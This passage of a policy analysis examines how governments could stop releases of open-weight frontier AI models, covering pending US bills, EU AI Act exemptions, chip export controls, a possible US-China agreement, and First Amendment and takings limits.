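The EU partly addresses this problem. Its threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, but the Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes. Officials can therefore correct the default one model at a time. If a ban worked this way, developers could not be certain in advance whether they were allowed to publish a model.

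### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no cut-off date for open releases in any of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so the government could stop open releases case by case.

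The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of it on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which officials have not yet written, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An open-weight model that met the standards could be released. But if the standards required developers to monitor use or correct faults after release, no open-weight model could meet them, and the standards would in effect ban such models.

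The draft's liability rules could matter as much as its tests. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can watch for such actions and fix the cause. But if courts treated a copy altered by a stranger as the developer's model, publishing weights would make the developer responsible for thousands of versions it had never seen. Few companies would take that risk, and their insurers might not let them.

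The draft would also allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to limit how fast companies improve their models or how much they put into developing them. These limits would affect training, so they would slow both closed and open models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would start in September 2028. Given how far open models trail closed ones, developers could have published weights as capable as the best closed models of late 2027 or even mid-2028 by then. The proposal leaves room for states to go further, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". A state could try to ban open releases by companies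 within its borders, but its residents could still download weights uploaded in other states.

The FRONTIER Act is milder. Jay Obernolte introduced the July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), with Trahan among the sponsors. PolicyRisk's summary, also titled *FRONTIER Act*, lists disclosures, audits and checks by licensed private verifiers. The Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

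An emergency power like this is useful against an open model only before its weights are published. If an American company sold access for twelve days before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials would have those twelve days to notice a danger and issue an order. If the company published the weights on the first day, an order could stop it from hosting the model but would not affect copies already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to most open releases anyway, because its definition of a frontier model covers only those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

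Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be the strictest on timing. It requires a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so no weights could come out while officials were still deciding. Depending on its view of open models, a government could use such a licence to stop them without passing a ban, or it could approve them all.

None of the bills was close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the July version pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

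### What the EU allows

The AI Act lets developers publish open-weight models of any size and gives some of these developers lighter duties. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

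The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open models below that threshold are exempt from the transparency chapter, while all models above it, open or closed, fall under the safety and security chapter. The final code of July 2025 kept this division. The safety and security chapter requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft does little for a model that anyone can download.

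Many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption at any size. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. A licence that requires large commercial users to negotiate separately, as some new Chinese licences do, does not meet this requirement.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, that power is useful only before publication, and the Act does not make developers wait for approval. The EU therefore has the kind of threshold and regulator that a cut-off date would need, but no rule that would keep a frontier model's weights secret.

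### What Washington could do alone

An American release ban would not bind the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open-weight models. To affect Chinese models, the United States would have to act on American websites, American customers or the chips that Chinese companies train on.

It could forbid Hugging Face and other American sites to host new Chinese weights. Most state laws on frontier AI place duties only on developers, as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act do, so this would need a law that also covers hosts. People would then download the files from Chinese sites instead. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 1.4 terabytes, and over a good office connection of one gigabit a second they would take

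1.4 × 10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^8) = 11,200 seconds ≈ 3.1 hours

A rule against running the model on American clouds would do more. The weights alone need the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost over half a million dollars, so most users would have to rent them, and American cloud companies would obey the law. But a determined attacker could rent abroad for perhaps $36 an hour, and the rule would barely affect smaller models.

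A ban on business use would be the easiest of these to enforce against big companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would be the least useful against criminals. It would mainly affect price and competition, as Amodei has argued.

In 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. SiliconANGLE writes that this would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. That probably overstates the legal effect, because the list restricts what people may send to a listed company, and downloading a model sends it almost nothing. A listing would still hurt the company's supply of chips and software, and cautious American firms would likely drop its models anyway.

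Sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised that possibility in July, around the time the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. But the main sanctions law doesn't let the president block the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Chinese weights would surely argue that a file of numbers is information. Congress might have to pass a new law to settle this.

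Chips are the more promising target. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints, and chips are easier to count than files. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

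Doubling the gap between releases would let closed models get much further ahead, without any law against publishing. If nobody else released a better model, open models would be about 247 days behind closed ones six months after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and 429 days behind after a year. Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu might publish a better model first, but they need chips too. The rule slows models that China's army keeps for itself as well as those with public weights, which is an advantage for people who fear China more than open weights.

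Chip controls also work slowly and incompletely. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, can use domestic ones, and can get more out of both with better methods. The controls could delay a dangerous open model by months or perhaps a year or two, but they can't ensure that no more are released after a set date.

### What needs Beijing's agreement

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from uploading model weights in China. It could enforce a ban because it licenses domestic AI services and large Chinese companies rarely defy it. A ban covering the United States and China would reach most of the leading open developers, though Mistral in France and others elsewhere could still publish weights unless their governments joined.

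An agreement about releases would be much easier to monitor than one about training, because anyone can see that a new frontier model is available for download, without inspectors or satellites. The difficulty would be deciding who was to blame. If the weights of a Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing network under a false name, the Chinese government could say they had been stolen, and that might be true. The agreement would have to make each government responsible for both leaks and deliberate releases. Otherwise, governments would have little reason to guard the weights well.

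Presidents Trump and Xi announced nothing close to such a ban when they discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of agreement on "joint guardrails" without describing any, and that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such commitment in the written statements. These accounts mention no limit on open weights, no cut-off date and no duty to publish training methods. A summit in September produced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which would be an obvious place to raise these measures.

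China would lose more than the United States from a ban on new open models. Such models are one of the few parts of AI where China leads, and they help its companies win foreign users who distrust American suppliers. In talks over a ban, Beijing would therefore expect something in return, and Plan A's offer of American training methods is one possibility.

### Are weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Courts have not settled whether it protects model weights. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections however the courts rule.

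The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to post an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is a means of expression, and that officials could not demand a licence before publication without strict safeguards. But the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and no final judgment on the old rules followed. Byrnes's remark that the encryption controls turned out to be unconstitutional is therefore only partly right.

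Other courts agreed that code is speech but did not give it full protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it. *Corley* is probably the closest case to a ban on uploading weights.

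Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. But researchers share them in order to discuss them, and a model's answers are made of words. If courts followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that a ban served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would easily meet the first condition. A dated ban would have more difficulty meeting the second, because it would block every new open-weight frontier model, including those that tests had shown to be harmless. A rule that blocked only models that failed a test would be easier to defend.

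But a testing rule gives officials discretion before publication, which worried the court in Bernstein's case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of justifying a refusal on the censor. A licensing law for weights could copy those rules, which would help a developer that suspected officials of blocking its model for political reasons.

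A law aimed at Chinese models would have one more precedent in its favour. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the government's fear that China would collect Americans' data justified the law. Downloaded weights don't send data to China when people run them on their own computers, so the government would need a different justification.

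### The exception for published material

US export rules may not work for a release ban, because they do not cover most software or technology once someone has "published" it, which includes posting it online for anyone to download. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to one engineer in Brazil but not to post them publicly, even though foreigners could then download them. In June 2026 the government used export law against Anthropic's closed models, whose weights were not public.

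The Biden administration kept to this principle in January 2025, when it issued the first export controls on model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted models whose weights had been published. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The government chose to exempt published material from the export rules, and it has limited that exemption before. Some encryption software remained subject to the rules even after publication, unless its author notified the government. The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for frontier weights, effective from a chosen date, without waiting for Congress. Developers would sue, and the courts would have to answer the free-speech question they avoided in 2000.

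### Forcing companies to publish their methods

Plan A would compel companies to publish their training code and research, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Training code is source code and research papers are plainly speech, so both have a stronger claim to protection than weights do. Courts accept laws that require a business to state plain facts about its products, such as a warning or a list of charges. A duty to disclose a company's entire source code and internal research goes well beyond that, and judges might examine it much more strictly.

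Companies would also argue that the government was taking their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given a regulator secret data about its pesticides. Publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it when the law promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted it after Congress changed the law, because the company then knew the regulator might disclose it and had accepted this in exchange for permission to sell.

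Kokotajlo describes the training record he wants as a list of ingredients, and in the closest case on disclosing such a list, the government lost. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the requirement down as a taking. The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret, and the state had offered nothing of value in exchange.

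These cases suggest that a disclosure law needs a cut-off date too. The government would probably have to pay for methods that companies developed before the law, when they could reasonably expect to keep them secret. For later methods, it could make disclosure a condition of a licence to train frontier models, which companies could choose not to seek. That condition might still be challenged under *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers who had to surrender part of their crop. The Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. A court would have to decide whether permission to train a frontier model is more like permission to sell raisins or pesticides.

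A treaty with China wouldn't remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. The limits wouldn't make disclosure impossible, since the usual remedy for a taking is money, but compensation for all the leading companies could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025, although a secret's value can differ greatly from what it cost to discover. A release ban would cost the government much less, because a company barred from publishing its weights still owns them and can still sell access to the model.
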